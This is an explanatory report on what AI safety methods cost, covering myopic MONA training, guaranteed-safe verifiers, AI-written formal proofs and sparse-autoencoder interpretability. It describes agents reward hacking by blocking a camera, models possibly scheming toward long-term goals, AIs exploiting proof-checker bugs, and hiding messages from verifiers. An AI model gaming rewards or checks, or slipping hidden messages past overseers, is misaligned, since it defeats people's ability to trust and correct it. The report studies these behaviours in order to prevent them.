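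Heath tried to replace the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with one that learns from examples. The learned overseer used two simple classifiers, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and one to predict whether it would lead to cheating. Its approval was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect oversight.

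That 88-point gap is a poor estimate of how much performance is lost by using MONA. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, while DeepMind had used about a million, and ran most configurations only once. The agent may not have trained long enough to learn the game. The absence of cheating isn't strong evidence of safety either, because an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little opportunity to cheat.

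### The cost of judging every step

Myopic training also requires judging very many steps. A reader responding to the post by Farquhar and colleagues imagined training a computer-using agent on a trillion small actions of ten tokens each. Three AI models would spend 10,000 tokens debating each action, so judging would take 1,000 times as many tokens as acting.

The reply was that an agent at this level wouldn't need such elaborate oversight, and that each step could include perhaps 100 of these actions. The same debate would then use only ten times as many tokens as the actions being judged. If each token took the same compute and this stage used all the training compute, training would take 11 times as much compute, a delay of about a year if effective compute grows tenfold a year. The delay would be shorter if this stage were only part of the training run, or if a single model could judge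 each step in a few hundred tokens.

Some mistakes by the overseer would do little lasting harm. For example, an agent booking a restaurant table might click on the menu because the overseer wasn't paying attention. The overseer could then approve going back and clicking on the booking link. The authors expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. To avoid obvious errors, they would show the overseer the immediate result of each action.

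An experiment on programming supports the idea that short-sighted training sacrifices little performance when mistakes are easy to repair. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two eight-billion-parameter models to fix programs over several attempts. They collected attempts in advance, gave each model a partial record of them, and rewarded it only for the next program it wrote. The models' success rates on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose by 9.0 and 6.2 percentage points, matching or beating two methods that trained on whole sequences of attempts.

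This is because a bad program doesn't prevent the next attempt from being perfect. An early mistake loses at most one attempt's reward, so the model can simply write the best program it can on each attempt. Chen and colleagues also point out that generating a whole sequence instead of one program multiplies the generation time by the number of attempts. On tasks like this, a myopic objective could be more training competitive than the usual one.

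But COBALT doesn't test MONA, because its reward was the share of hidden tests each program passed. This gave the researchers a reliable measure of success, so they didn't need an overseer to predict anything. Mistakes in much practical work are also harder to repair. A software agent that chooses a poor database design may cause problems that don't appear until hundreds of steps later, and an overseer would have to recognise the mistake when the agent made it.

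### Strategies that nobody would approve in advance

Even a conscientious overseer would reject some brilliant ideas. In AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, top players thought the program's 37th move was a blunder and understood only later how good it was. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. This is the most serious objection to MONA's performance competitiveness, because people want advanced AI partly for ideas they wouldn't have had themselves.

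They reply that Go has a perfectly specified reward. The program either wins or loses, so a baffling strategy that keeps winning must be good. With a flawed reward, a baffling strategy that scores well might instead be exploiting the flaw, and people may be unable to tell whether it is. They think it is worth giving up the good baffling strategies along with the exploitative ones in sufficiently superhuman systems.

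MONA also allows an AI to do things its overseer couldn't have done. Judging a plan is often easier than inventing one, so an overseer can approve ideas it wouldn't have thought of. An AI could also carry out familiar plans much faster and on a larger scale than people can, or explain an unfamiliar plan well enough to win approval. MONA rules out only strategies that remain unconvincing even after the best available explanation, but nobody knows how much of the value of advanced AI would come from those.

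When asked why companies hadn't adopted MONA if it worked, the MONA researchers declined to speculate about companies but said that developers probably wouldn't want it because there wasn't yet much serious reward hacking. The paper likewise advises against using MONA on current systems and recommends better monitoring first, except where even a low rate of disguised failure would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor. This advice dates from early 2025. Agents now work on longer tasks, which give them more opportunities for multi-step cheating but also require more foresight from an overseer.

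### Whether the model itself becomes myopic

A myopic objective controls what training rewards, but the resulting model could still plan ahead. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. A model might also acquire long-term goals that differ from its reward, then use the current step to commit its later selves to pursuing them. Farquhar and colleagues consider this concern reasonable and credit it largely to discussions such as Richard Ngo's *Arguments Against Myopic Training*.

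Farquhar and colleagues defend MONA on the grounds that it removes one cause of such behaviour. They proved that a MONA agent has no incentive from its training objective to control later states or rewards, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent could still come across a multi-step trick by accident if each step happened to look good to the overseer, but they consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such tricks. The proof doesn't cover goals that the model acquired in some other way, so they don't guarantee that a MONA agent won't scheme.

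They also tested whether MONA could remove an existing habit. They took a Camera Dropbox agent that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. It learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to train a new agent. This suggests that MONA can remove the trick as well as keep an agent from discovering it. But the agent was a small network trained only on this game, so the result is weak evidence about how MONA would affect a large language model that already has long-term goals.

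## What would formal safety guarantees for AI require, and are they affordable?

Better training can make an AI less likely to misbehave, but it can't guarantee its behavior. Guaranteed-safe AI would leave the model as it is and let its outputs take effect only after they pass a mathematical check. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) defined this family of designs and argued that it could plausibly remain competitive with AI that has no guarantees. Critics doubt that the check can work outside narrow, well-understood settings. If they are right, these designs would exclude much of what customers want from AI.

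### What a guarantee covers

A guaranteed-safe system adds three parts to the AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI's output meets the specification, or a proven limit on the probability that it doesn't, in a form other people can check.

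The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so it doesn't cover events that the model leaves out. It also doesn't cover the AI's goals or reasoning, because the verifier checks only what the AI proposes to do. A company could therefore use the same AI as its rivals with no extra training compute, which makes the design training competitive. The company would still be at a disadvantage because it would have to build the other parts and because the verifier would block some useful actions.

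Safety guarantees vary in strength, and a proof that failure is impossible is only the most extreme kind. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and put ad hoc testing at level 1. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the tester knows how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unexamined. A level 9 verifier gives an upper limit that the true probability of failure never exceeds.

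### A drug-infusion pump

Suppose an AI sets the hourly dose of a drug for a hospital patient (the example and its numbers are invented). A simple world model gives the concentration in the patient's blood an hour later as

c_next = (1 − k) × c + u / V

Here *c* is the current concentration in milligrams per litre, *u* is the dose in milligrams, *k* is the share of the drug that the body removes in an hour, and *V* is the volume in litres that the drug spreads through. Patients differ, so the model gives ranges for *k* and *V* instead of exact values, such as 0.1 to 0.3 for *k* and 30 to 50 for *V*.

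The specification needs two limits because the drug is toxic above 10 mg/L and doesn't work below 4 mg/L. With only the upper limit, a pump that never delivered the drug would pass.

To prove that a dose is not toxic, the verifier checks the worst case, a patient who removes the drug slowly and has a small volume for it to spread through. If the concentration is at most 10 now, a 30 mg dose leaves it at no more than 0.9 × 10 + 30/30 = 10. The same reasoning applies every hour, so the proof covers treatment of any length.

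But the patient who removes the drug fastest needs at least 60 mg an hour to stay at 4 mg/L, since 0.7 × 4 + 60/50 = 4. No fixed dose is both safe and effective for every patient the model allows, so the verifier has to reject every fixed dose. A blood test can solve this problem by narrowing the ranges.

| What the model assumes | Highest dose proven non-toxic | Lowest dose proven effective | Doses the AI may choose |
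|---|---|---|---|
| *k* from 0.1 to 0.3, *V* from 30 to 50 | 30 mg | 60 mg | None |
| *k* from 0.25 to 0.3, *V* from 45 to 50 | 112.5 mg | 60 mg | 60 to 112.5 mg |

A more precise world model gives the AI more freedom, and somebody has to pay for the precision.

The proof would still fail to protect a patient if a nurse loaded the wrong drug, the motor jammed, or the patient's kidneys failed and *k* fell below 0.25. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for such events. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε per step, a policy that meets the specification in the model should meet it in reality for *n* steps with a probability of at least

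(1 − ε)^n

With ε at one in 10,000 per hour, that is 99.3% over a three-day treatment but only 42% over a year of continuous use. They would therefore add a monitor that compares measurements with the model's predictions and switches to a simple backup controller when the two diverge. Turning the AI off may not be safe, since stopping the pump would also harm this patient.

### An assistant that sends emails

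The same method is harder to apply to an office assistant that writes and sends emails, because its world model would have to describe what people do after reading a message. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling unpredictable people by listing everything they might do and requiring the specification to hold in every case. But a recipient could do something harmful in response to almost any email. An accountant, for example, might take "Yes, go ahead" as permission for the wrong payment. If the model includes every possible response, the verifier can approve almost nothing. Excluding the far-fetched responses would require a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. The researchers doubt that this is possible, and point out that such a model would itself be a general AI.

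Writing the specification is no easier. A rule that emails must not harm anyone might forbid rejecting a job applicant or warning a customer about a fault. Advice can also turn out to be harmful because of facts that neither the sender nor the assistant knows. A developer could substitute something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but a capable AI might then find ways to do harm that nobody complains about.

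Rules about the email itself are easier to guarantee. For example, the assistant could be allowed to write only to approved addresses, attach nothing from the payroll folder and send at most 20 messages a day. Ordinary software can enforce such rules without a world model. They would prevent some serious accidents, but they don't cover what the message says, so an email to an approved colleague could still contain a damaging lie.

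A developer could also restrict the content. Nora Ammann, now director of the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, suggests a strict version in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). If the verifier also proves that a solution is the only correct one, the AI can't hide a message in its choice of solution. It can only give the answer or decline, which conveys one bit of information. An email can be worded acceptably in many ways, so the nearest equivalent is a short list of approved replies. An assistant that had to choose one of 15 replies or send nothing could convey at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits per email. Such an assistant might be able to send appointment reminders, but much simpler software can do that too.

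Bengio co-authored the framework, but by 2026 he doubted that anyone could write a formula for harm, so his Scientist AI relies on a description in ordinary language. On the framework's 0-to-7 scale for specifications, a natural-language description interpreted by a black-box AI is only at level 2. Bengio's approach could estimate whether an email is harmless but could not prove it.

### Where the money and performance go

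Engineers already build world models by hand for aircraft controllers and other systems whose surroundings they know well. A less orderly domain takes more work. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme page of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a team that interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library and mathematical models of the processes involved. This work covered one part of one industry. Domain experts also have to check a model, especially if an AI helped to write it, and update it when the domain changes.

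Agreeing on a specification takes more negotiation than computing. For the pump, doctors and regulators would have to agree on the two concentration limits and an acceptable chance of breaking them. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set such risk limits through collective deliberation. That deliberation may take longer than the engineering, particularly where a limit that protects one group burdens another.

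Proving even relatively simple properties of software has traditionally required scarce specialists, though AI is making proofs cheaper to produce. Checking a finished proof is easy by comparison.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a developer can spread much of the cost over many AI systems. Suppose the world model and specification for a power grid cost £10 million, and verifying each new AI against them costs another £0.5 million. If the alternative is £2 million of testing for each AI, guaranteed safety becomes cheaper overall once the developer has verified seven AIs. But a company entering ten unrelated domains would have to pay most of the £10 million ten times. A developer of general-purpose AI therefore saves much less this way than a grid operator that replaces its controller every year.

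The performance lost depends on how often the verifier finds a proof and on what happens when it doesn't. Suppose an unrestricted AI would cut a grid's running costs by 10%, while a conventional backup controller cuts them by 2%. If the verifier approves the AI's actions 60% of the time, the combined saving is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%

The operator loses about a third of the AI's benefit. That loss is a substantial alignment tax if rivals may run the AI without a verifier. But if regulators would otherwise allow only the backup, the guarantee more than triples the saving, so the tax is negative. The tax is therefore lowest in industries that already refuse to use machines they can't trust.

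A less demanding proof can also recover some performance. Ammann describes a verifier that checks only that the backup controller could still return the system to safety after the next couple of steps, rather than that the AI's whole plan is safe. The AI can then take actions whose distant consequences nobody can prove safe, as long as the backup can take over in time.

### Dickson's doubts about modelling the physical world

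Andrew Dickson, in one of the two critiques that Ammann considered most substantive, argues that proofs apply to simplified descriptions of the world and not to the world itself. The engineers of the Perseverance rover, for example, had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that it would land successfully on Mars or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson also thinks that strong guarantees would need impossibly complete data about the starting conditions.

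Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the real temperature is 20 or 45. If a model's range always contains the real value, anything proven for the whole range also holds in reality. The pump's verifier, for example, doesn't need the exact concentration of the drug already in the blood, only an upper limit of 10 mg/L.

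This answers the demand for complete data, but a model can be true and still useless, like the pump's wider ranges. Ammann's example of a good simplification is the simulation used to train a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot. It represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot learned to beat most people. But Ammann acknowledges that the simulation had no proven limit on its error, so the example shows that a rough model can be good enough for training a robot to play well, but doesn't show that such a model can support a guarantee.

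The dispute is sharpest over machines that make DNA, which a malicious person or AI could use to produce a virus. Dickson doesn't expect anyone to prove such a machine safe. Ammann suggests testing whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and rejecting the sequence if one could. This avoids simulating a whole human body, but Ammann concedes that it would also block some helpful gene therapies. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, proposes in a comment on the same post that a biosafety board list the permitted sequences. Proving that the machine makes only those sequences is far more feasible, but safety then depends on the board's judgement, and a scientist with a new sequence has to wait for approval.

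Dickson also expects guarantees to hold only for short periods. Ammann answers that short periods are enough if the system can repeatedly renew its proof or hand over to the backup. This answer is convincing for a grid or a pump, where operators can correct many problems before they cause damage, but less so for actions that can't be undone, such as disclosing a secret.

Another objection is that a buyer can't tell whether their machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann would use cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware to tie each proof to a particular machine. These measures would add to the cost, and the buyer would still have to trust whoever made the hardware.

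### Hatfield-Dodds on moving the difficulty

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software-testing tool Hypothesis, objected in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that the framework hasn't solved the safety problem but has "just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to spend that effort directly on identifying threats and working out how to prevent them.

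Dalrymple and colleagues had already argued that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can challenge them. Moving the difficulty into the world model can also reduce it. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so an engineer might find it easier to check the rules than the program. The pump benefits similarly, because its model fits on one line while the AI choosing the dose may have billions of parameters. The email assistant doesn't, because a model of its recipients could be more complicated than the assistant.

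Hatfield-Dodds also thinks even a small language model is far too large to verify formally. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the proofs are about the formal world model, not the large AI. A separate objection is that conventional software, which is easier to verify, won't outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. This objection applies to proposals to replace neural networks with verified programs, but not to the version Omohundro defends, in which a verifier stands between a neural network and the world.

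Hatfield-Dodds's most damaging criticism, made in a comment on Ammann's post, is that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but current and near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are important. He conceded that different people often make the two arguments. He also asked why anyone with a guarantee would need a monitor. The framework includes one because the guarantee is only as good as the world model, and the monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong.

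In the post, Ammann accepts much of the main criticism. Ammann considers natural language too open a domain for a formal specification of safety, and recommends the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and some research processes but not for chatbots. Ammann also argues that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses. Securing power, water and computer systems would also limit the damage that an unsafe AI could do elsewhere. That is a good reason to fund the work, but a company selling a general assistant would still have no guarantee for its main product. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work the approach could cover. Those who replied outlined some further restrictions but gave no figure.

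Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender thought this was unfair because the framework was less than a year old, and pointed to ARIA-funded projects that would test it.

### What ARIA has paid for

ARIA gave its Safeguarded AI programme £59 million. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, describes the original plan as showing that advanced AI could be economically valuable in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a verifying "gatekeeper". Dalrymple, the programme's first director, is now its technical adviser.

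In a call for applications, ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for a first phase and planned £8.4 million for a second. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding. ARIA (2025) offered £14.2 million for the supporting software. By August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* site listed 22 theory projects, seven of them closed. The programme's funding page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, marks the £18 million machine-learning area as cancelled.

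| Part of the programme | Original plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Mathematical languages for models, specifications and proofs | 15 projects active and 7 closed in August |
| Software and interfaces | £14.2 million for three to six teams | Fully funded |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit organisation | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Applications, first phase | £5.4 million for ten teams | Nine teams funded, with projects continuing to completion |
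| Applications, second phase | £8.4 million | Dropped |
| Cybersecurity | No separate budget | £22 million for eight projects, with a further call open |

Faster progress in AI was the main reason for these changes. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary AI companies would probably soon develop many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to produce. He had also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would reject every application for the money. Commercial progress is partly good news for a state programme, since it may supply an expensive component for free.

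The same progress weakened the case for gatekeepers. ARIA had hoped to offer guaranteed-safe systems as an alternative to general chatbots, on the hypothesis that companies might not make the riskiest AI openly available. It now regards that hypothesis as false. A gatekeeper reduces risk less if people can use equally capable AI without one. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

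Cybersecurity is a more promising starting point, because software is easier to describe mathematically than a patient or a supply chain. It also has a precedent in an earlier American defence programme, in which verified software components withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a piloted helicopter. ARIA's new projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones, and a separate team of attackers will test the results.

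By late 2026, ARIA's programme page described funded projects, models and tools under development, but no finished gatekeeper. The programme is due to end in 2027. In its original call for applications (reposted by Funds for Companies), ARIA aimed to challenge the claim that guaranteed-safe AI adds no economic value beyond mainstream AI. The first-phase teams can still provide some evidence on that claim, but ARIA dropped the larger phase planned to follow.

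## How far has AI lowered the cost of formal proofs?

The verifier in a guaranteed-safe system needs formal proofs, which specialists used to write by hand over months or years. AI can now write many of them. By a rough comparison, verifying ordinary software costs perhaps a fiftieth as much per line as it did in 2009, although the recent proofs cover simpler properties. Formal proofs about large neural networks are still not feasible.

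### How a computer checks a proof

Suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*. Tests can try only some pairs, but a proof covers all of them. If *a* is greater than *b*, the program returns *a*, which is at least as large as both. Otherwise it returns *b*, which is at least as large as both.

A formal proof spells out this kind of reasoning down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. That takes so many steps that a computer normally does the checking, as the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A person or an AI writes the proof in a language such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of rules and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The same rules apply even if an AI arrived at the proof by guessing.

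On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The next day, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved exactly the right statement and that several independent checkers accepted it. The statement is short, and experts had vetted it long before. Mathematicians could therefore accept the proof even though none of them had read it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another just over three minutes on 64.

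Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines; the original was more than 200 times as long. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six kernels run on this version accepted it.

Checkers can have bugs. Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in discovered flaws in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI asked for a proof might exploit such a flaw instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner hadn't seen one do so without being told to. Running several checkers reduces the risk, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the Lean community used it to check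 the Riemann proof.

### What seL4 cost

The best-known measure of the effort needed to verify software comes from seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the core of an operating system, and it controls what every other program can reach. *Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, gives the figures for 2009, when the team first completed the proof. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and none of the assembly. It ran to 200,000 lines of Isabelle, all written by hand.

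The project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools. The team thought it could repeat the work in under ten. Verification exposed 144 bugs in the C code, compared with 16 found earlier through testing and student projects.

Gernot Heiser of the seL4 team put the kernel's cost at under $400 per line in microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016). This covers design, programming and proof but not one-off tools, and comes to about $3.5 million in total. Pistachio, an earlier kernel built in similar circumstances without a proof, cost a third to half as much. Verification therefore added 100–200% to the cost, a large disadvantage for a company with competitors. seL4 was still cheaper per line than conventional high-assurance software, which one supplier had estimated at $1,000 per line.

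Before AI could help, Heiser's colleagues had started to reduce the effort of proof by designing Cogent, a programming language that generates part of the proof automatically. Proof effort fell from 1.4 person-years per thousand lines for seL4 to 0.6 for parts of a file system, but the Cogent file systems put about twice the load on the processor. Heiser also warned against drawing strong conclusions from small pieces of code, because effort grows roughly with the square of a program's size. A program ten times as long would take about 100 times the effort, or ten times as much per line.

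### From exercises to real programs

In September 2025, AI could write verified code for many short exercises. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write a program for each and prove that it met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language in which software fills in much of the proof, 44% in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny code correct, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

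Small models were improving too. *ATLAS* (December 2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that solved 65.8% of a benchmark of basic Dafny tasks when given five attempts at each. GPT-4 had the top score, 53.4%, when the benchmark came out. These results predate the models of 2026, and the tasks are far shorter than real programs.

By October 2026, Claude was proving properties of software that people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Anthropic and the verification company Theorem chose 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned those tests into proofs that no input under 64 MB would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantees apply only to the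 tests' 239 entry points, within a simplified model of the processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs, according to the headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. That is about 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации* (2026). The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. Because Claude worked on the compiled code, nobody had to rewrite the libraries in a special language such as Cogent.

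That same month, the security firm Zellic announced a proof covering everything a small Linux program does on an ordinary x86 processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, credits the proof to frontier models and expert guidance.

### How far the cost has fallen

The best estimate of what AI-written proofs cost comes from mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of AI agents translated the known proof into Lean in under two weeks, using about six billion output tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* prices those tokens at $300,000, based on what Anthropic charges for a comparable model. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had received £1 million to run a five-year human project on the same theorem, wondered whether Anthropic had spent more.

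The finished proof has 13 million lines, so it cost about 2.3 cents per line. If Claude's proofs about software cost the same per line, the 600,000 lines of proof for a typical library program would cost about $14,000. Comparing this with seL4 assumes that each line of C compiles to five instructions. seL4's proof cost $200–270 per line of code, which is the difference between seL4's $400 per line and the $130–200 implied for Pistachio.

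| | seL4, 2009 | Typical library program, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 18,000 instructions, or about 3,600 lines of C |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Estimated cost of the proof | $1.7–2.3 million | $14,000 |
| Estimated cost per line of C | $200–270 | $4 |
| What the proof establishes | The kernel does what its specification requires | The program doesn't crash on inputs under 64 MB |

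On these assumptions, the cost per line has fallen by a factor of 50 to 70. With ten instructions per line of C instead of five, the factor would be about 30. The biggest reason for caution is that the newer proofs establish much less, as the last row shows, since a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. The 2026 estimate also leaves out the text the agents read, the salaries of the researchers who built the system, and any failed attempts whose tokens were not counted in the Fermat run.

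Lines of proof are a poor measure of work, as the shortened Riemann proof shows. Heiser complained in microkerneldude's *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) that papers misleadingly compare lines of proof per line of code across systems. The calculation above partly avoids this problem by pricing the code instead of the proof, but it still assumes that a line of Rocq costs as much to produce as a line of Lean.

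Individual projects point to large but unreliable savings. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes how Claude formalised a new theorem in financial mathematics in Isabelle, the language of the seL4 proof. Claude produced over 100,000 lines in three weeks on an ordinary subscription, with little more than encouragement to keep going. Category's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about a blockchain that took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. The proof's developers now expect that agents could do over 95% of the work, leaving about one day's work for a person. But in Fiducia's *Claude vs student Rocq proof*, a developer spent about $3,000 and four days on a proof that Claude never finished, with five intermediate results still unproved.

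If effort still grows with the square of program size, a sixtyfold fall in the price of proofs would let the same budget verify a program only about eight times as long (√60 ≈ 7.7). seL4's proof budget would then cover roughly 67,000 lines of C.

How much verification hurts competitiveness also depends on what unverified code costs. Adding $4 of proof to a line that costs $130–200 to write raises its cost by only 2–3%. But AI has made writing code cheaper too. If an unverified line also cost $4, the proof would again double the cost, although the total would be far smaller.

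### What cheaper proofs do for AI safety

Cheaper proofs lower the cost of securing the software around an AI, such as the code that confines an agent to certain files or limits an email assistant to approved addresses. The seL4 kernel is a good foundation for this because it can isolate programs from one another. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains seL4's proofs, finished proving that the kernel stops one application from learning another's information without permission on AArch64, a common family of processors. The company had proved the kernel's basic correctness on the same processors more than two years earlier, so work of this quality is still slow.

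Proofs also let people use answers from an AI they don't trust. If the AI supplies a program with a proof that the program meets its specification, a proof checker can confirm the proof regardless of the AI's motives. This could remove much of the human review that makes an adviser slow, at least in mathematics and programming.

People still have to make sure that the specification is right. If it only ruled out overdoses, a drug pump that never ran would meet it. Buzzard gives an example from mathematics in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is false because it doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of that version, but other mistakes can make a statement easier to prove.

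Such gaps are common. OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results in October 2026, and 290 of them came with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of these, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. Just reading the statement can take a lot of work. For one famous theorem about finite groups, the necessary definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who had carefully checked them all.

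*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs get cheaper, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. A proof checker can't establish that a world model matches reality, so specification and modelling may account for most of the cost of a guaranteed-safe system. Even a correct proof about a program doesn't cover the software and hardware that run it. kirancodes' *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified compression program and finding a memory error in the Lean software that ran it. Claude's library proofs similarly don't cover hardware faults or problems that arise when several parts of a program run at once.

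### Proofs about neural networks

Proving something about a neural network is harder than proving something about the software that runs it, because the network's behaviour depends on a huge number of learned values. Researchers usually try to prove that its output stays acceptable over a range of inputs. For an image classifier *f* and a picture *x*, for example, they may try to prove that

f(x′) = f(x) whenever |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*

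If this holds, changing each pixel's brightness by up to ε never changes the label. The guarantee covers only pictures very close to *x*, and the original label could still be wrong.

Many neural networks use neurons that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each neuron therefore has two cases, and 300 neurons have 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues avoided examining most of these combinations and verified networks of this size, with about 13,000 parameters each, from an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. One property they checked was that a network would never report the way clear when another aircraft was approaching from directly ahead.

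A faster method calculates the range of values each neuron could produce, one layer at a time, but the ranges can become too wide to be useful. Suppose two neurons output the same number *x*, between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two ranges separately gives a range from −1 to 1. This error can grow with every layer until the verifier can't prove a property that is true. By the early 2020s, tools such as α,β-CROWN combined this method with the case-by-case method and could verify image classifiers with millions of parameters against small changes to a picture.

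Language models have billions of parameters, and even a small change to their inputs can matter, as when adding the word "not" reverses an instruction. There is also no accepted way to write "this model won't deceive its users" as a mathematical condition on its inputs and outputs.

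## What does it cost to build a model whose workings can be read?

Formal proofs about large neural networks are out of reach, but interpretability researchers are looking for ways to find out what a network computes by examining its internals. A developer could add reading tools to a finished model or train a model that is readable from the start. A less demanding option is to rely on the reasoning that models already write down, and to make whatever sacrifices are needed to keep that text informative. The added burden ranges from almost nothing to a thousandfold increase in compute.

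### Decoding a finished model

Each layer of a language model represents a token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Reading them one by one reveals little, because a network seems to store many more concepts than it has numbers and spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a simpler network meant to separate the concepts. It converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, only a few of which can be non-zero, and then converts the latents back into activations.

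Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one on GPT-4 at OpenAI. Their version computes

z = TopK(W_enc × (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec × z + b

Here *x* is the list of activations, *z* is the list of latents, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. TopK keeps the *k* largest latents and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts *W_enc*, *W_dec* and *b* to make *x̂* as close to *x* as possible. Ideally, each latent corresponds to something a person can name, though it's easy to name one wrongly. One latent found in earlier research responded to "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an automatic test gave a high score to the explanation that it responded to every "stop".

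The GPT-4 autoencoder had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens. OpenAI has kept GPT-4's dimensions secret, so any figure for the compute is a guess. If the layer were as wide as GPT-3's, at 12,288 numbers, training the autoencoder would have taken at most about 10^23 operations, or 0.5% of the 2 × 10^25 that outsiders commonly estimate for GPT-4 itself. But this autoencoder covered only one layer. Covering 96 layers, the number in GPT-3, would add nearly half to GPT-4's training compute, a delay of about two months if effective compute grows tenfold a year.

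Using the tool also takes compute. At the same width, translating one token's activations into 16 million latents takes about 4 × 10^11 operations, as many as a model with 200 billion active parameters needs to process the token. A company that decoded one layer of such a model for every token would double its running costs. Decoding only a sample of conversations would cost far less.

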